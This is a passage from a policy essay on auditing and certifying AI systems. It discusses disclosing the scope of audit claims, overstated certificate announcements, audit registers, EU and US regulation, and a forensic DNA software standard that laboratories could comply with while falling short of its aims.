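A stricter rule would require companies to state the scope and date of every claim. Larkfield's claim might then read: "From January to June, version 3.2 selected women for shop jobs at 85% of the rate for men. An auditor we paid checked our calculation. The audit did not cover other jobs, later versions, age or disability, and 15% of applicants did not state their race." This is short enough for a web page, and it would have prompted the hospital's manager to ask about nurses. Few companies will write it voluntarily if honest warnings cancel the benefit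 of the label, as the robo-adviser experiment hinted. A rule that applied to every company would at least stop candid companies from losing out to vague competitors.

Public statements about AIUC-1 certificates can go further than the certificates support. KPMG's certificate covers one named agent, and a KPMG representative told CFO Dive that it was "evidence of rigor" but did not eliminate risk. When the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a non-profit that keeps a public register of security assessments, added AIUC-1 to its register, it said that customers could now identify providers that "have demonstrated safe, secure, and reliable AI agents". A certificate is evidence that an agent met a standard on certain tests. It does not show that the agent is safe, and a customer reading the Alliance's statement could easily assume that the provider's other agents had passed as well.

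Companies should arguably have to publish unfavourable findings too, including the note in which Larkfield's auditor listed the missing race records. If this duty applied only to finished audits, a company could avoid it by cancelling an audit that was going badly. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors could record their questions, measures and pass marks before they see any results, and that a supervisory body could run a public register of companies, auditors and recent conclusions. If the register also listed each audit at the start, readers could see which audits never produced a result, and a company could no longer show one pass and hide two failures. A company could still avoid bad news by never commissioning an audit, so the duty would work best for products that need one anyway.

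Consumer-protection law already covers the worst claims, as the IntelliVision case showed. The Federal Trade Commission's Green Guides, its 2012 guidance on environmental advertising, would be a good model for more detailed rules. They advise companies not to use a seal that doesn't make clear what it is based on, because customers will assume it covers more than it does. Under the guides, a company also needs evidence for everything the seal reasonably implies, even if a third party awarded it. In the European Union, the 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices bans traders from falsely claiming that a public or private body has approved a product. But that directive protects consumers, and most buyers of audited AI are businesses.

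### Who sets the rules now

The law does not require an independent audit of most AI systems. *Can AI be Auditable?* notes that the EU's AI Act requires one only in some cases. The Act, as adopted in 2024, classes hiring software as high-risk but generally lets the company that makes it assess its own compliance. The European Commission has asked two standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to work out the technical details. Industry experts do much of the drafting at these organisations, which will largely decide what compliance means.

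US laws that apply to leading developers mostly concern disclosure. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to disclose how involved outside evaluators were in their assessments of catastrophic risk. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about that risk, which could cover an exaggerated account of an audit. But Brundage and colleagues point out that laws in this area generally require a company to have a safety policy but specify little of what it must contain. An auditor who checks compliance is therefore mostly checking whether the company kept its own promises.

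At the federal level, the accord's commitment to hire auditors is voluntary. The VET AI Act, a bill introduced in the Senate in 2024, would have had NIST write guidelines for outside evaluators of AI, also voluntary. Brundage and colleagues see government purchasing as a middle course. A health or defence agency could refuse to buy an AI system unless an accredited auditor had audited it at a stated level. This would not impose a new duty on the whole industry, but it would not affect developers that sell nothing to the government. Brundage and colleagues are much warier of protecting developers from lawsuits in return for an audit, because developers could then gain a valuable legal privilege from a shallow audit.

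### Audits that complied and missed the point

All these proposals assume that a standard improves the audits done under it. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) examines a case where one may not have helped. Forensic laboratories use probabilistic genotyping software to interpret samples that contain several people's DNA. An analyst enters an estimate of how many people contributed DNA, and the software calculates how much more likely the evidence is if the suspect was one of them than if not.

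Each laboratory has to test the software before using it on real cases. A 2020 American standard, ASB 018, sets out what these tests must include. Researchers compared its requirements with five reports on STRmix from four laboratories, reading each requirement as leniently as the wording allowed. All five reports could count as compliant but fell short of what the standard's writers seem to have wanted.

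The main purpose of the tests is to establish which kinds of sample the software can reliably be used on. None of the five reports set such limits. American courts have excluded results from samples outside a laboratory's tested range, but if the laboratory never sets a range, the defence cannot challenge a result on that ground.

The researchers traced this and other gaps to the wording of the standard:

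| What ASB 018 requires | What laboratories could do and still comply |
|---|---|
| "Consider" the effect of a wrong estimate of the number of contributors | Give the software the true number, which an analyst on a real case doesn't know. Two of the four laboratories did so in their main accuracy tests. |
| "Address" accuracy and consistency | Report error rates without saying in advance what would be acceptable. One laboratory found that the software missed up to 16% of true contributors and concluded that it had performed as expected. |
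| Perform "sufficient" studies | Choose any sample size. To see whether repeated runs agreed, one laboratory used a single four-person sample and another used eight samples. |

The first of these is a serious omission, because a test that supplies the correct number of contributors will make the software look more reliable than it is in practice. In a New York audit that did use analysts' own estimates, the analysts underestimated the number in 25 of 40 five-person samples.

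The study does not show that laboratories exploited the wording. Only one of the five reports claimed to comply with ASB 018, and three were finished before it existed. All five concern the same product, which about 90 American laboratories use. A real assessor might read the requirements more strictly than the researchers did, and two of the researchers often testify as expert witnesses in cases of this kind. But anyone can check the wording, and at least one court has already treated compliance with the standard as a reason to admit the evidence.

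Jin and colleagues recommend that a standard specify who must do each task, the minimum they must do, and which steps later ones depend on. Under ASB 018, for example, laboratories must test samples like those they plan to analyse, but they need not record which samples those are. The researchers also want people with opposing interests, such as defence lawyers, to help write standards, because laboratories that must follow a standard will naturally ask for flexibility.

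The same lenient reading is a good test for newer proposals. Tomar's field 4 calls for rerunning the audit but doesn't set the number of reruns, so a company could do ten and publish the one closest to its original result. The field should set a number and require the company to publish every rerun. Field 8 lets the auditor leave out very small groups, so a company could set the minimum size just above that of a group with a bad result. A "level 2" audit could rest on a handful of interviews with staff the company picked.

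### Whether to wait for better standards

Early practice can become a bad rule, so the genotyping study might seem to support waiting until a standard is good before anyone relies on it. Laboratories apparently wrote four of the five reports without reference to ASB 018, yet all four could comply with it, which suggests that the standard fitted what laboratories already did. AI auditors who start now could similarly persuade a future standards board that whatever they do is good practice.

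But waiting has drawbacks too, because companies are already selling these systems and buyers have to choose with whatever evidence they have. Auditors also learn by doing audits, and a board would write better rules with a few hundred reports to study. Certification under ISO/IEC 42001 also began before all the rules were in place. According to Sensiba, the American accreditation body approved its first certifier in September 2024, ten months before ISO/IEC 42006 set out what certifiers must be able to do. New York's law, despite its many faults, also made some useful figures public.

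Lawmakers can reduce the danger by giving early rules an expiry date and not letting companies use a pass under those rules as a legal defence. They can also begin with disclosure, which requires much less agreement than setting a pass mark. Larkfield could disclose today that it doesn't know the race of 6,000 applicants, even though experts may argue for years about what makes a hiring tool fair.
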